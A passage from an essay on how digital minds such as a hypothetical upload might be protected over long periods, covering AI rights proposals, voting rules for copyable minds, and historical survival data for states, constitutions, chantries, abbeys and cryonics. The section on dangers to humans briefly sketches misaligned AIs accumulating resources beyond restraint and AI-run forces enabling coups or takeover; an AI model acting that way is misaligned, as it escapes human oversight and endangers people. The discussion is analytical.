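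Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can. Humans and AIs could not rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because the victims of a breach would not be left to sue. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as humans supplying some computing power in return for a cure for a deadly cancer. Over many years, the gains to both sides from such deals become so large that neither would want to give them up for a victory today. Salib and Goldstein compare this to relations between countries, which are less likely to go to war if their economies depend on each other.

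The argument applies only to someone who expects to be around long enough to collect the gains. Suppose free uploads bring Hanna's republic 10 a year in taxes and trade. Seizing them would bring 60 at once, but only 4 a year afterwards, because forced workers do less. A leader who expects to stay in office for twenty years gets 200 by leaving them free and 140 by seizing them. One who expects to stay for five years gets 50 by leaving them free and 80 by seizing them, and will seize them unless someone who expects to be around longer can stop it. This is one reason to give the decision to a parliament or a court that expects to outlast any leader.

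Salib and Goldstein base their argument on human safety, though they think the same rights would also protect the welfare of any AIs that have it. Their argument fits a dangerous AI better than it fits Hanna, because nobody needs to give a retired bridge engineer rights to stay safe from her. She might still benefit if the law covered every digital mind, because a government that robbed her would alarm other minds it had reason to fear. But a government that could tell which minds were powerful could break its promises to the rest.

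### Why humans might want lasting protection too

Humans may come to need stable institutions as badly as Hanna does. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of very tentative claims, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) raise the same worry as Caplan about humans who live alongside fast digital minds. If wars, revolutions and seizures of property happened once per century of experience in a society running at 1,000 times human speed, a human who lived to 80 would face 800 of them. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that human security requires "ultra-stable peace and socioeconomic protections".

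They draw that conclusion only for humans, but digital minds would also benefit from a lasting peace. If both groups would suffer when the rules broke down, each has some reason to defend the rules when the other is the victim, as the game with the government requires.

Humans might still ask for a very stable order that protected only their own property. That would be risky, because the balance of power may change. In their earlier paper *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom treat the long-term safety of humans and animals as the difficult part, since digital minds could come to outnumber and outpace them. One approach they mention is to create a large majority of contented digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement and will design their successors to want the same. Humans would then depend on the goodwill of whoever is in power, as Hanna does now. By then,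 a rule that the strong must respect the weak would be more useful to humans than a rule that favoured them because they were in charge.

Humans and digital minds could both do very well out of a compromise. Shulman and Bostrom compare three options: giving all resources to humans, giving them all to digital minds that get far more welfare from each unit, and giving those minds 99.99 percent while humans keep 0.01 percent. Measured by total welfare, the split is about 99.99 percent as good as giving digital minds everything. Ordinary humans might find it at least 90 percent as good as having everything themselves, because an economy of digital minds would be so rich that even a tiny share would be a fortune. These gains might lead both sides to agree to the split beforehand, but they give the digital minds little reason to leave the humans' share alone afterwards.

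### Votes for minds that can be copied

A vote gives officials a reason to care about people who have little else to offer them. But suppose Hanna's republic has ten million voters and gives every digital mind a vote. A candidate pays to copy one loyal supporter, and the number of copies doubles every day. After 24 days, almost 17 million copies can outvote everybody else, including Hanna. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

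The simplest change is to make anyone who copies themselves divide their vote among the copies, so that copying adds no voting power. Shulman and Bostrom think humans would adopt some rule like this if they could duplicate themselves, and that applying it to digital minds may therefore be fair.

Making copies share one vote has awkward results for long-lived minds. A copy that split from Hanna 500 years ago may no longer agree with her about anything, yet each would have only half a vote. A hostile ministry could also copy her nine times without her consent, edit the copies to support it, and control nine tenths of her vote. The rule would have to exclude copies made without consent, and officials would need a way to recognise them. Sharing votes also would not stop a candidate from building millions of new minds that are not copies of anyone.

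To prevent that, the republic would have to limit the creation of minds. Shulman and Bostrom mention quotas, or requiring anyone who creates a mind to first post a bond that covers its needs. The bond would keep new minds out of poverty, but a rich party could afford many bonds. A quota would work better, though the officials who set it would decide how many voters each faction could make. The republic might instead give digital minds as a group a veto over laws on copying, editing and deletion, whatever their number. Humans would then have little to fear from a sudden increase in digital voters, but whoever made copies fastest could still gain control of that veto and use it against minds like Hanna.

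### When their work loses its value

Hanna's skill as an engineer protects her only while people need it. A firm may soon be able to buy a mind that checks bridge drawings better than she does, at a hundredth of the cost. *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004) identifies large, rapid changes in relative power as the source of a type of commitment problem found in many kinds of bargaining. A side that is about to become much stronger cannot convincingly promise not to use its future advantage, so the other side may prefer to fight while it still has a chance.

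Salib and Goldstein expect humans to have something to sell to AIs for much longer than many people think, in part because humans may remain better at some tasks. Even a worker who is worse at everything can be worth hiring, because the better worker has limited time. But the wage may not cover the cost of staying alive. If Hanna can earn two cents an hour and her hardware costs five, she will run out of money even though she has a job. Shulman and Bostrom warn that competition could push wages below what humans or obsolete digital minds need to survive.

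Property would help her more than work. If she uses her earnings to buy part of a power station, she will still have an income after her skill is worthless, provided that newer minds respect her ownership. They have some reason to, because one day they will be obsolete too. A generation that robs its predecessors teaches its successors to do the same, so generations can protect each other as the two groups in Weingast's game can. This stops working if a generation expects to be the last, or if its members can upgrade themselves indefinitely to avoid falling behind.

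Owners can also replace digital workers far more easily than human ones. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a conqueror who massacres a human population destroys the country's production, whereas one who hacks or replaces a digital population and leaves the hardware intact gets the production. A data centre's owner could break a strike the same way, by restoring the strikers from backups made before they had any complaints. Paul Christiano's secure homes would prevent this and so give a strike some force, though the owner could still run other workers on the same machines.

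A paused mind cannot strike, vote or sue, so somebody has to act for it, such as a trustee or a running copy of the same mind. Bostrom and Shulman say existing AI systems are in a similar position, since they generally cannot defend any interests they may have and would depend on human advocates. They recommend keeping enough information about today's most advanced AIs to reconstruct them later, and suggest that spending around 0.1 percent of an AI's budget on this may be reasonable.

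Self-interest may also give paused minds some allies. If most digital minds expect to spend some time paused, for repairs or to save money, those who are awake have a reason to defend the rights of those who are not, much as healthy people pay for health insurance. This would be less help to a mind that had been in storage for 100,000 years, after everyone who knew it had gone, and its trustee, like any other protector, could fail.

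### Minds made to obey

In Weingast's game, a government can wrong one group only if the other stays passive, and a government that could design digital minds could create a passive group. Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent may not protect minds that were engineered to give it. Even without engineering, one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass" if employers wanted such workers. Those minds might have votes, savings and the right to sue, but never use them against their employers. Hanna would also have less bargaining power, because firms could hire these minds whenever she refused a job.

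Bostrom and Shulman would try to avoid creating any mind that is likely to be miserable, even one that would approve of having been created. For changes to existing minds, they suggest that an earlier saved state should be able to observe the effects and veto them. If the ministry edited Hanna to enjoy her servitude, the Hanna of last year could look at the result and refuse. This safeguard cannot help a mind that was compliant from the start, since it has no earlier self to object. Other minds would have to object on its behalf. Independent digital minds would have a selfish reason to do so, just as trade unions oppose forced labour partly because it undercuts their members' wages.

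Humans may want to use the same methods for their own safety. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether people may design digital minds to support the rights and privileges of existing humans, and they see some case for it. A programmer has to give a new mind some preferences, and a mild concern for humans might not cause the inner conflict that people fear in a genetically engineered child. They leave the question open. If the designers succeeded, humans would be safer, but the digital minds would also be less likely to resist mistreatment by humans.

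### The danger to humans

Any power that protects Hanna from a hostile ministry could also help a dangerous mind resist an honest ministry. A misaligned AI with a bank account could buy computers, hire people and grow until nobody could restrain it. Bostrom and Shulman think such AIs might seriously threaten civilisation until law enforcement learns to handle them, and that governments may have to watch them closely and restrict their creation in the meantime.

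Salib and Goldstein would also prefer the law to delay powerful AI agents until developers can make them reliably safe, but they doubt that a ban would work worldwide. If such agents are coming anyway, withholding rights does not make them harmless, and it leaves them with nothing to lose by attacking. This is a good reply as long as the AIs have more to gain from trade than from conquest, but it fails if they can take everything at little risk. Bostrom and Shulman describe how that might happen without an early war. A society with access to resources in space could quickly outgrow those without it, and could then coerce them easily.

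One proposal is to restrict AIs during the dangerous period, preserve copies of them, and compensate them once it is safe. That might be the fairest plan available, but the AIs would have to rely on a promise they had no power to enforce.

A government with an army of obedient AIs would endanger both humans and digital minds, because it would no longer need the support of either. Bostrom and Shulman therefore want people to build AI police and soldiers only under the joint control of several parts of society, with active measures to prevent a coup. If humans and digital minds each held a share of that control, neither could easily use the army against the other. AI enforcers might help maintain an agreement to share control, as long as neither side had hidden a flaw in them.

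Some digital minds could never take part in these bargains. Shulman and Bostrom say that an ethics based on bargaining comes "perilously close" to the idea that might makes right, and that it offers no guidance to people who want to help the vulnerable regardless of what the vulnerable can give in return. An emulated mouse might be able to suffer, but it could not sign a contract or go on strike, and it would be safe only if someone with power chose to protect it.

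## How long states, regimes and constitutions have lasted

Nobody has yet had to protect a digital mind, so estimates of how often protectors would fail have to start from institutions that protected other things. Historians and political scientists have measured how long hundreds of states, regimes and constitutions lasted. These measurements are relevant to both questions on which pessimists and optimists disagree, which are how likely a protector is to fail in a given year and whether that risk falls as the protector ages.

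Hanna relies on a state, a regime and a protection, which can fail at different times. The state is the republic, an organisation that rules a territory. The regime is the set of rules by which people in the republic win and keep power. The protection is the clause that forbids anyone to copy, edit or run her without her consent. A coup could end the regime without ending the state, and a parliament could repeal the clause without changing the state or the regime. Most of the statistics concern states and regimes, but Hanna needs to know how long officials would obey the clause.

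### States

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues tested whether states become more likely to end as they age in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023). They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to work out how the risk of death changes with age. The main sample contained 324 states from between 2000 BC and AD 1800, and the team repeated the analysis on 291 states from Seshat, a large databank of historical societies (team member Luke Kemp, in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes*, 2025).

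In both samples the risk of ending rose for about two centuries and then stayed roughly level. People's risk of dying, by contrast, doubles every six or seven years, as Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) points out, so few live past 100. Because the risk for states levels off, a few have lasted for thousands of years. But a state that has survived for 600 years seems to be no safer than one that has survived for 300, so institutions that protect digital minds may not become more secure as they age.

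These results depend on what counts as the end of a state. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) uses the date historians broadly agree on for a significant change in a state's form, function or independence. By this standard, the Roman Republic ended when it became an empire, and a Chinese state ended when one dynasty replaced another. Dynasties tend to be short-lived because families die out or quarrel over the succession, but the pattern remained when the team excluded dynasties.

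Kemp also describes an earlier study of 42 ancient empires, which found a constant risk, so an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. The newer samples are much larger, but they may make young states look safer than they were, because states that collapsed within a few years left fewer records and Kemp included only states whose institutions could work without a charismatic ruler. That rule might exclude a conqueror's realm that fell apart at his death. *Cliophysics*, a study of African political systems, found that the risk in some countries is high at first, then steady, then rises again with age, while other countries show different patterns.

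Scheffer and colleagues suggest that environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that enrich a few people might weaken states over time, but their statistics cannot show which of these matters. Scheffer says in *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), an article in Wageningen University's magazine Resource, that a state's form of government made very little difference to its chances of survival. Size doesn't seem to help much either. The historical database *Cliopatria* covers nearly 700 large states and empires from 3400 BC to 2024, and most of them, including the largest, lasted only a few centuries.

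The survival analysis stops at 1800, partly because many later states still exist and partly because the researchers think modern states work differently. For the later period, political scientist Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* reports that nearly half the states on the map in 1816 have disappeared. Some disappeared without being conquered, such as Bavaria, which joined the new German Empire by treaty. States between two rivals were the most vulnerable to conquest, according to *Tanisha Fazal*, an E-International Relations interview about the book.

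Conquest became much rarer after 1945. Fazal credits an international norm against it, which the United States has backed, and warns that violent state death could become common again if American power or preferences changed. The norm may have helped groups that compete for territory without foreign recognition more than it helped recognised states. Their death rate appears to have fallen more since 1945, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo's description of a book by the political scientist Douglas Lemke that covers both.

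A state can also be counted as surviving even when it has failed to protect its people. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) offers a stricter version of Kemp's data, in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, and a military coalition restored Kuwait's independence within seven months. By this standard Kuwait never ended, but an occupier could copy every mind in a data centre in far less time than that.

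### Regimes

Regimes fall more often than states do. Omar al-Bashir lost power in Sudan in April 2019 after 30 years. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig count this as the end of a regime in *Are We On the Cusp of a Global Wave of Regime Change?*, although Sudan continued to exist as a state.

The same three political scientists compiled a much longer record in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig 2018), which lists more than 1,900 regimes in 197 countries, colonies and semi-independent territories between 1789 and 2016. They define a regime as the written or unwritten rules that are essential for choosing leaders and keeping them in power. A regime ends when those rules change substantially, whether through a coup, a lost war, an uprising or the government's own reforms, so an ordinary election defeat doesn't end one.

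Between 1880 and the First World War, 1 to 5 percent of regimes broke down each year. In 1848, when revolutions spread across Europe, about 20 percent did, and the rate was almost as high in the years just after each world war. Relatively few regimes have broken down since 1995. The risk to a regime that protects digital minds therefore depends heavily on the year. With a steady 1 percent annual risk, a regime has a 37 percent chance of lasting a century, but if the risk rises to 20 percent in one of those years, the chance falls to 30 percent.

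Djuve and colleagues find that regimes are more likely to break down in poor countries, during economic slumps, and where the government mixes democratic and autocratic features. Scheffer found little difference between forms of government, but he studied the end of whole states before 1800. If Hanna can choose where to live, the modern evidence favours a rich country with a well-established democracy.

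Researchers can get very different lifespans from the same history. Geddes, Wright and Frantz treat Iran as having one regime from 1925 until the Shah fled in 1979. Djuve and colleagues, whose dataset is newer, divide those years at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and again at the coup of 1953. Over the years and countries that both datasets cover, Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes and Geddes, Wright and Frantz count 487, so regimes appear to fail nearly twice as often in the newer dataset.

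The end of a regime may also be an improvement. Djuve and colleagues record a new regime when a country with contested elections extends the vote from men to all adults. They might therefore record a breakdown if a republic gave digital minds the vote, even though Hanna would probably be safer afterwards.

### Constitutions and the promises in them

A clause in a constitution is the closest thing in these datasets to the promise Hanna relies on. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton traced 792 constitutional systems in independent countries from 1789 to 2006. They count a constitution as ended when a government formally suspends it or replaces it without following the constitution's own amendment procedure. By 2006, governments had replaced 518 and suspended 82, and 192 were still in force. In their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*,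 they estimate that only half last more than 19 years.

A constitution's risk of ending also changes with age. *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (I-CONnect, 2009), by a co-author of the book, reports that the risk rises to about 27 deaths per 1,000 constitutions a year at age 15, then falls to about 20 by age 50. Norwegian marriages follow a similar curve, with divorces peaking after six years. These figures don't fit the 19-year estimate, because even if 27 in 1,000 constitutions failed every year, half would still be in force after 25 years. The pattern of rising and then falling risk may be more reliable than the rates themselves.

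An old constitution might be safer because its citizens have had time to agree on what counts as a violation. In Weingast's game, citizens who agree on this can restrain a government. Elkins and colleagues (2006) argue in an early draft that people learn to recognise and value constitutional limits only with time.

But the average risk can fall even if no constitution ever becomes safer. Suppose half of all constitutions have a 6 percent chance of failing each year, the other half have a 1 percent chance, and these chances never change. The average risk starts at 3.5 percent. After 50 years, about 95 percent of the fragile constitutions and 40 percent of the sturdy ones have failed, and the average risk among the survivors is 1.3 percent. An upload choosing a protector could still favor an old constitution, since it is more likely to be a sturdy one, but she could not expect a new one to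 become safer as she waited. The earlier failure of fragile states should likewise have lowered the average risk among older states. Scheffer and colleagues found that it rose instead, which suggests that many states do weaken with age, unless missing records explain the difference.

Constitutions and regimes often end at different times. Pinochet's dictatorship introduced Chile's constitution in 1980, and it survived the return to democracy, though with large amendments. Colombia passed through several regimes under a single constitution. The Dominican Republic wrote 29 constitutions from 1844 onwards and remained authoritarian under all of them. Elkins and colleagues find that countries adopt a new constitution within three years of about half of all transitions to democracy, and of a third of transitions to authoritarian rule.

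A protection can end before the constitution that contains it. Elkins and colleagues identified 1,677 amendments, any of which might have removed a right while the constitution officially remained in force. Governments can also suspend a right in an emergency. Abraham Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the right to challenge imprisonment in court, during the American Civil War, and Indira Gandhi suspended elections in India in the 1970s. Elkins and colleagues think wars and other crises are especially dangerous because they tempt leaders to exceed their powers.

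Officials can also ignore a right. Since 1870 the American constitution has forbidden states to deny citizens the vote because of their race, but from the 1890s to the 1960s Southern states kept most Black citizens from voting. The country survived and the ban stayed in its constitution, so a study of constitutions would record no failure. Hanna's clause could fail in the same way if inspectors stopped visiting the data centre.

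A protection can also outlast both the regime and the state that granted it, if a successor decides to honour it. In 1769 George III granted a charter to Dartmouth College, in the British colony of New Hampshire. After American independence, New Hampshire's legislature tried to take control of the college by changing the charter. In 1819 the US Supreme Court ruled that the charter was still a binding contract, even though Britain no longer governed New Hampshire. The college waited three years for the ruling, and a delay that long could be disastrous for a digital mind, because its new keepers could copy or edit it at once.

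New governments often keep much of what they inherit. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.53 between a new constitution and the one it replaced. When a constitution was only amended in a given year, the correlation between the versions before and after was 0.98. A particular clause's chance of surviving, which these figures don't measure, probably depends on who would defend it. A clause protecting a paused upload might have no defenders, unlike one protecting a college, which has graduates and lawyers to speak for it.

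A protection can last for more or less time than the regime that adopted it. Suppose Hanna's regime has a 2 percent chance of falling each year, and there is a separate 1 percent chance each year that officials will repeal or ignore her clause. If every new regime dropped the clause, the clause would face a total risk of about 3 percent a year and last about 33 years on average, compared with 50 for a regime. If every new regime kept it, only the 1 percent risk would remain, and the clause would last about 100 years on average. Hanna would gain more from persuading future rulers to keep the clause than from making the present ones slightly more secure.

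### What the lifespans imply

Converting a lifespan into a yearly risk requires an assumption about how the risk changes over time. The simplest is that it stays constant. Kemp mentions a separate database of historical crises in which states lasted 201 years on average, so a constant risk would be about 1/200, or 0.5 percent a year. If half of all constitutions fail within 19 years, their yearly risk k satisfies (1 − k)¹⁹ = 0.5, so k is about 3.6 percent. If half of the states that existed in 1816 were gone by 2007, when Fazal's book came out, their yearly risk would be about 0.36 percent.

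| What might fail | Yearly risk, if constant | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State that existed in 1816 | 0.36% | 70% | 3% |
| Premodern state | 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% |
| Regime, at the lowest rate for 1880–1914 | 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| Regime, at the highest rate for 1880–1914 | 5% | 0.6% | practically zero |
| Constitution | 3.6% | 2.6% | practically zero |

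None of these studies fully supports a constant risk. Scheffer and colleagues found a constant risk only after a state's first two centuries. If young states are safer, more than 61 percent of them reach 100 years, but older ones must then have a risk above 0.5 percent a year to bring the average lifespan down to 200 years. Fewer than 0.7 percent would probably reach 1,000 years. For constitutions, assuming a constant risk underestimates survival at older ages. A constitution that has lasted 50 years, and keeps the 2 percent annual risk that I-CONnect reports for that age, has about a 13 percent chance of lasting another century. The figure for the states of 1816 combines a period when conquest was common with one when it was rare, so it may overstate the risk today.

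The errors are small compared with the reduction in risk Hanna needs. The premodern risk is 500,000 times higher than the 1 in 100 million a year that would make a million years of protection almost certain. Even if historians have overestimated it by a factor of ten, an ordinary state would have almost no chance of protecting her for that long, though it might protect her for a century.

### Famous survivors

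In a large enough group of institutions, some will last a long time by luck, so the very old ones that people often cite as evidence that institutions can last may not have been better built than the others. If 324 states each had a constant 0.5 percent risk of ending each year, about two would be expected to reach their thousandth year, even though all were equally well built. A historian who studied only those two might credit their wise laws or strong walls, even though many of the states that had ended had the same laws and walls.

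Some long-lived states are also less continuous than they look. Japan's imperial family has reigned for well over a thousand years, but Djuve and colleagues count six regimes in Japan since 1789 alone. A clause tied to the emperor's name would have had a better chance of lasting than one tied to whoever held power. The Byzantine Empire has no single clear end date, because historians could choose 1204, when crusaders sacked Constantinople and divided the empire's territory, or 1453, when the Ottomans took the city. Scheffer and colleagues used both early and late dates for doubtful cases like this.

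The datasets also leave out some long-lived institutions. Kemp excluded the Venetian Empire and the Papal States because their dates were too uncertain or it was unclear whether they qualified as states, and he excluded all city-states. Venice and the Papal States each governed for about a thousand years, so leaving them out could make states look slightly shorter-lived than they were.

### Whether AI would change the odds

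Finnveden and colleagues argue in "AGI and Lock-In" that AI could remove the main causes of past failures, such as succession and rebellion. If they are right, the risks in the table do not apply to AI-run institutions. The decline of conquest since 1945 is the best evidence in these studies that a major danger can shrink. It resulted from a change in the world around states and benefited states of every age. Optimists could therefore accept that states don't grow safer as they age and still expect states in a later era to be safer.

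Removing one cause of failure may leave protectors exposed to another. Conquest became rare after 1945, but coups were especially common in the 1960s and 1970s. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a computer simulation of Old World history with a similar pattern. Neighbours annexed about 70 percent of the simulated states, and the rest collapsed from within, mainly because the elite had too many members for the positions available. The largest empires had few rivals able to invade them, and all of them collapsed from within. The simulation assumes farming societies, so an AI-run state might not share this weakness, but it would still face internal dangers as well as invaders.

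AI may add causes of failure that no earlier state faced. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) warns that modern states are so closely connected that trouble in one can spread to many others, as it did in the financial crisis of 2007–2008. AI-run protectors that all used the same software would be even more vulnerable to this. Scheffer thinks modern technology and economic cooperation might instead make states more stable. No state has been run by AI, so we can't settle this from history.

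The record is also far too short to show that the yearly risk of failure is very low. Kemp's longest list of states begins in about 3100 BC, so it covers roughly 5,000 years, and nobody has observed any institution for even 10,000. N years of protection without a failure show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the yearly risk is below about 3/N. If all 324 premodern states had lasted 200 years and none had ended, together they would provide about 65,000 years of evidence, enough to show that the risk was below about 1 in 22,000 a year. Showing that it was below 1 in 100 million would take 300 million years without a failure, or 300,000 years for a thousand AI-run protectors working side by side.

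Hanna would therefore have to decide whether to trust an AI-run protector long before its record could justify a promise of protection for a million years. She could look at how well it had handled smaller crises and whether it had corrected its mistakes, but she would still depend on engineers' arguments about dangers that had not yet appeared. Pessimists have a similar difficulty, because centuries of failures by human governments cannot prove that every possible institution has some minimum yearly risk of failure.

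Tim Lenton, one of Scheffer's co-authors, told Washington State University that some societies came through crises and lasted much longer, but "had to reinvent themselves in the process". Elkins and colleagues similarly find that constitutions last longer when people can amend them easily. But each time an institution reinvents itself, somebody might drop Hanna's clause. An AI-run protector would have to keep that clause through every change, for longer than any state has existed, while changing almost everything else about itself as the world changed.

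## How keepers have treated those who cannot defend themselves

A state can last for centuries and still break its promises to some of the people in it. In Weingast's game, a ruler keeps promises only to those who can punish a broken one, alone or with allies. Hanna might be able to do that while she is running, but not while she is paused. Other people have depended on promises they could not check or enforce, including the dead and people whose bodies were frozen in the hope of revival. How their keepers treated them is some guide to how Hanna's might treat her.

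### Prayers for the dead

Many medieval Christians believed that most souls suffered in purgatory before they reached heaven, and that a priest could shorten the suffering by saying masses for them. Rich people therefore founded chantries, leaving land or rents to pay a priest to say masses for a particular soul, usually their own. The kings of England and France founded some of the earliest in the 1180s. Most founders paid for only a few years of masses, but the richest paid for masses for ever, and often wrote rules for choosing and supervising the priests.

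In 1545 Henry VIII needed money for a war with France, and Parliament gave him power over the chantries' property for the rest of his life. He died in January 1547, having closed few of them, if any. That December, Parliament passed a second act on behalf of his son, Edward VI, who was ten. The act, reprinted in Gee and Hardy's *Documents Illustrative of English Church History*, begins by condemning "vain opinions of purgatory" and then gives the king every chantry that had existed in the previous five years. The act closed more than 2,300 chantries and guild chapels.

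The act treated the living much better than the dead, who had no claim. Priests who lost their posts were to receive pensions for life. If a founder had required the priest to run a grammar school, the king's commissioners could set aside land to keep the school open. They could also order that a chantry's payments to the poor continue for ever. In practice, much of the property went to friends of the court, and many places lost their teachers.

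Many guilds, which were associations of craftsmen and traders, had also paid for masses. Under the act, the masses ended but the guilds had to keep paying the same sums every year, now to the king. Hanna's trust could fail in the same way if it kept collecting and spending its income after a government had given it another purpose.

Founders who had set up endowments for a fixed number of years did better in one respect. The king took the income only until the term ended, and the land then went to whoever would otherwise have received it, whereas he kept the land of perpetual endowments.

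The people who wrote the act believed that masses could not help the dead, so they did not think they were cheating anybody. A future government might conclude that software cannot be conscious, as some philosophers and biologists already believe. It would then see the electricity that keeps Hanna running as a waste of money, and might feel that it was correcting a superstition. It might accept this belief more easily if it needed the money for a war. Unlike a soul in purgatory, Hanna could argue with the officials if they left her running, but not if they paused her.

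Promises that never expire also accumulate. By the 1150s, the monks of Cluny, in France, had agreed to say so many masses for the dead that their abbot stopped accepting new endowments. Paused minds could become a burden in the same way. If Hanna's republic accepted 1,000 of them a year and none left, it would be storing ten million after 10,000 years. Even if each cost very little, people might wonder why they were paying for millions of strangers from the distant past.

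### Why abbeys lasted longer

Some religious foundations have lasted far longer than most states. Rost, Inauen and colleagues (2008), in *The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys*, studied all 133 Benedictine abbeys for men that had ever existed in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland. By 2008, the abbeys had lasted 604 years on average.

The researchers then made the count stricter. They ignored the years before 1000, when the Benedictines had not yet developed a distinct form of monastic life. They also ignored temporary closures, but counted an abbey as two if it had closed completely and later reopened. This gave them 150 abbeys with an average life of 463 years, more than twice the 201-year average for states in the database that Kemp mentions.

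| What happened to the abbey | Share of the 150 |
| --- | --- |
| Outside forces closed it, mainly in the Reformation or when governments seized church property | 53% |
| It was still open in 2008 | 17% |
| It failed through mismanagement, such as poor discipline, debt or a lack of recruits | 13% |
| Its monks lost control of it, in some cases through a hostile takeover | 7% |
| It became a collegiate church, whose members could own private property | 6% |
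| Its monks chose to close it | 4% |

The 150 abbeys lasted about 69,000 years in total, and about 125 of them ended. That gives a rough hazard rate of 0.18 percent a year, or one ending for every 560 years or so. Only about 40 of those endings came from internal failures (mismanagement, loss of control, or conversion to a collegiate church), a rate of about 0.06 percent a year.

Rost and colleagues credit the way the abbeys governed themselves. Monks joined for life, so they had reason to complain about a bad abbot instead of leaving. They had a say in how the abbey was run, lived by a written rule that had changed little since the first millennium, and answered to outside supervisors from their order. The sample contains no internal failures after 1862.

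Good internal government gave abbeys little protection against a ruler who wanted their property. Rost and colleagues concede that wealth or a poor reputation may have made some abbeys more tempting targets, but they think the monks could do little to prevent these closures. The closures came in waves, mainly in the sixteenth and early nineteenth centuries. If ten abbeys in the region had each held a copy of Hanna, a fire in one would have left nine copies, but a single change of policy could have closed most of the abbeys within a few years. English Benedictines followed the same rule, yet Henry VIII's government had closed all their abbeys by 1540.

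An abbey also had a great advantage over a chantry, because each generation of monks lived there and benefited from keeping it going, whereas the person a chantry existed to help was dead. Hanna would therefore be safer if other uploads ran her data centre and lived in it, though they might still neglect her. Abbeys also said masses for dead benefactors, and the study measures how long the abbeys survived, not whether the monks were still praying for a man who had given them a field 400 years earlier. As the abbeys that became collegiate churches show, an institution can keep its buildings and income after giving up its rule.

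### Frozen bodies

Cryonics is the practice of freezing people soon after death in the hope that future medicine will revive them. Nobody has revived a frozen person, and many scientists doubt that anyone ever will. Still, cryonics is the closest existing thing to storing a paused mind. A frozen patient cannot complain, needs care for an unknown length of time, and depends on people in the future for revival.

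R. Michael Perry (1992), a cryonicist, found records of 17 people frozen up to the end of 1973. All but one of them later thawed.

Nine people thawed in an underground vault that Robert Nelson, who ran the Cryonics Society of California, had bought in a cemetery at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles. In May 1970 he put a capsule holding four bodies there. It needed regular refills of liquid nitrogen, but the relatives were no longer paying for them. Nelson later told a court that he had maintained it for another year and a half, and Perry concludes that he then quietly let the four thaw. A second capsule held three people, including an eight-year-old girl. Its insulation was faulty and nobody checked it often enough, and in about 1974 it turned out to have been without nitrogen for a long time. Nelson removed the last two patients in 1979 and said afterwards, "Who can guarantee that you're going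 to be suspended for 10 or 15 years."

Relatives sued Nelson and Joseph Klockgether, a mortician who had helped him, and a court awarded them nearly a million dollars. The magazine Cryonics reported that two children of one patient had each won about $213,000 from Nelson, for fraud and emotional distress and as punishment. Nelson never paid any of it, though Klockgether's insurance paid $400,000. The damages were for what the relatives had suffered, and nobody could claim anything for the patients, who had lost whatever chance they had of being revived.

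Like Nelson, the Cryonics Society of New York depended on relatives. It looked after its patients reasonably well, but only while their families paid. If a family stopped paying, the society handed back the capsule with the patient inside, which avoided the legal trouble that Nelson ran into. One son stopped paying after he moved to Australia. Another patient's relatives gave up after two weeks.

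Devoted keepers also failed at times. Nicholas DeBlasio, a policeman, kept his wife frozen in a vault in New Jersey for most of the 1970s. The capsule had no gauges, so he had to open it to check on her, and he also liked to see her. Ice often jammed the lid. In 1978 somebody broke the ice with a hammer or something similar and damaged the insulation. The capsule failed again in 1979 and in 1980, when DeBlasio gave up.

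James Bedford, frozen in January 1967, was the only early cryonics patient who stayed frozen. His son moved him from place to place for about twenty years and then gave him to the Alcor Life Extension Foundation, a cryonics organisation, where Bedford was still frozen when Perry updated the history in 2014. This was mostly luck, because it depended on his son never losing interest.

Perry advises entrusting frozen patients only to people who have arranged to be frozen themselves, because they will one day need the practice of caring for patients to continue. The same self-interest might lead digital minds to defend those already paused. Perry says that when several patients' money ran out, such people saved them by keeping only the head, which is much cheaper. In 1983 one family turned down a free offer of this kind and had their relative thawed and buried. Perry belongs to the movement he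 is praising, but he names his cases, and he reports that failures are now rare.

Later organisations also stopped relying on relatives for money. At Alcor, members arrange the full payment in advance, usually through life insurance, and part of it goes into a trust that is meant to cover storage from its investment returns. Suppose a patient's storage costs $1,000 a year and the trust holds $50,000 for it. If the investments earn 2 percent a year after inflation, the trust can pay for storage forever. If they earn 1 percent, the money lasts about 70 years. The main risk to the patient is then a long run of poor returns rather than a son who decides to stop paying, which is probably an improvement. But a large fund also gives people a reason to steal it, as happened with the chantries.

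One commenter on an online forum thought that cryonics patients needed a durable guardian that would move or destroy their bodies if the political situation became frightening, but said that no such guardian exists. People with other aims can join a guardian's board, its mission can drift, and an enemy can act before it has time to respond. The commenter still hoped that precautions could reduce the danger to an acceptable level. In 2020 Alcor's magazine, Cryonics, ran an article called "How to Sustain an Organization for Over a Century". That is an ambitious goal for a small charity, but a century is a tiny fraction of the time that Hanna might need.

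In at least one case, a court upheld a patient's wishes. Alcor froze a woman in 1990, and it later emerged that she had written in her will that she did not want this. Her husband argued in court that she had revoked the will, but he lost, and she was buried in 1994. A court can therefore act for someone who cannot speak, if she has left clear instructions and somebody brings them to the judge.

The record of cryonics contains evidence about how patients are lost but none about capture, because nobody can copy a frozen body and a thief could do nothing with one. Hanna's files would be far more attractive to steal. They would also be easier to keep than a body, because they don't need a delivery of liquid nitrogen every few weeks and can be stored in several cities at once.

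### A rule that stops trusting guards after 100 years
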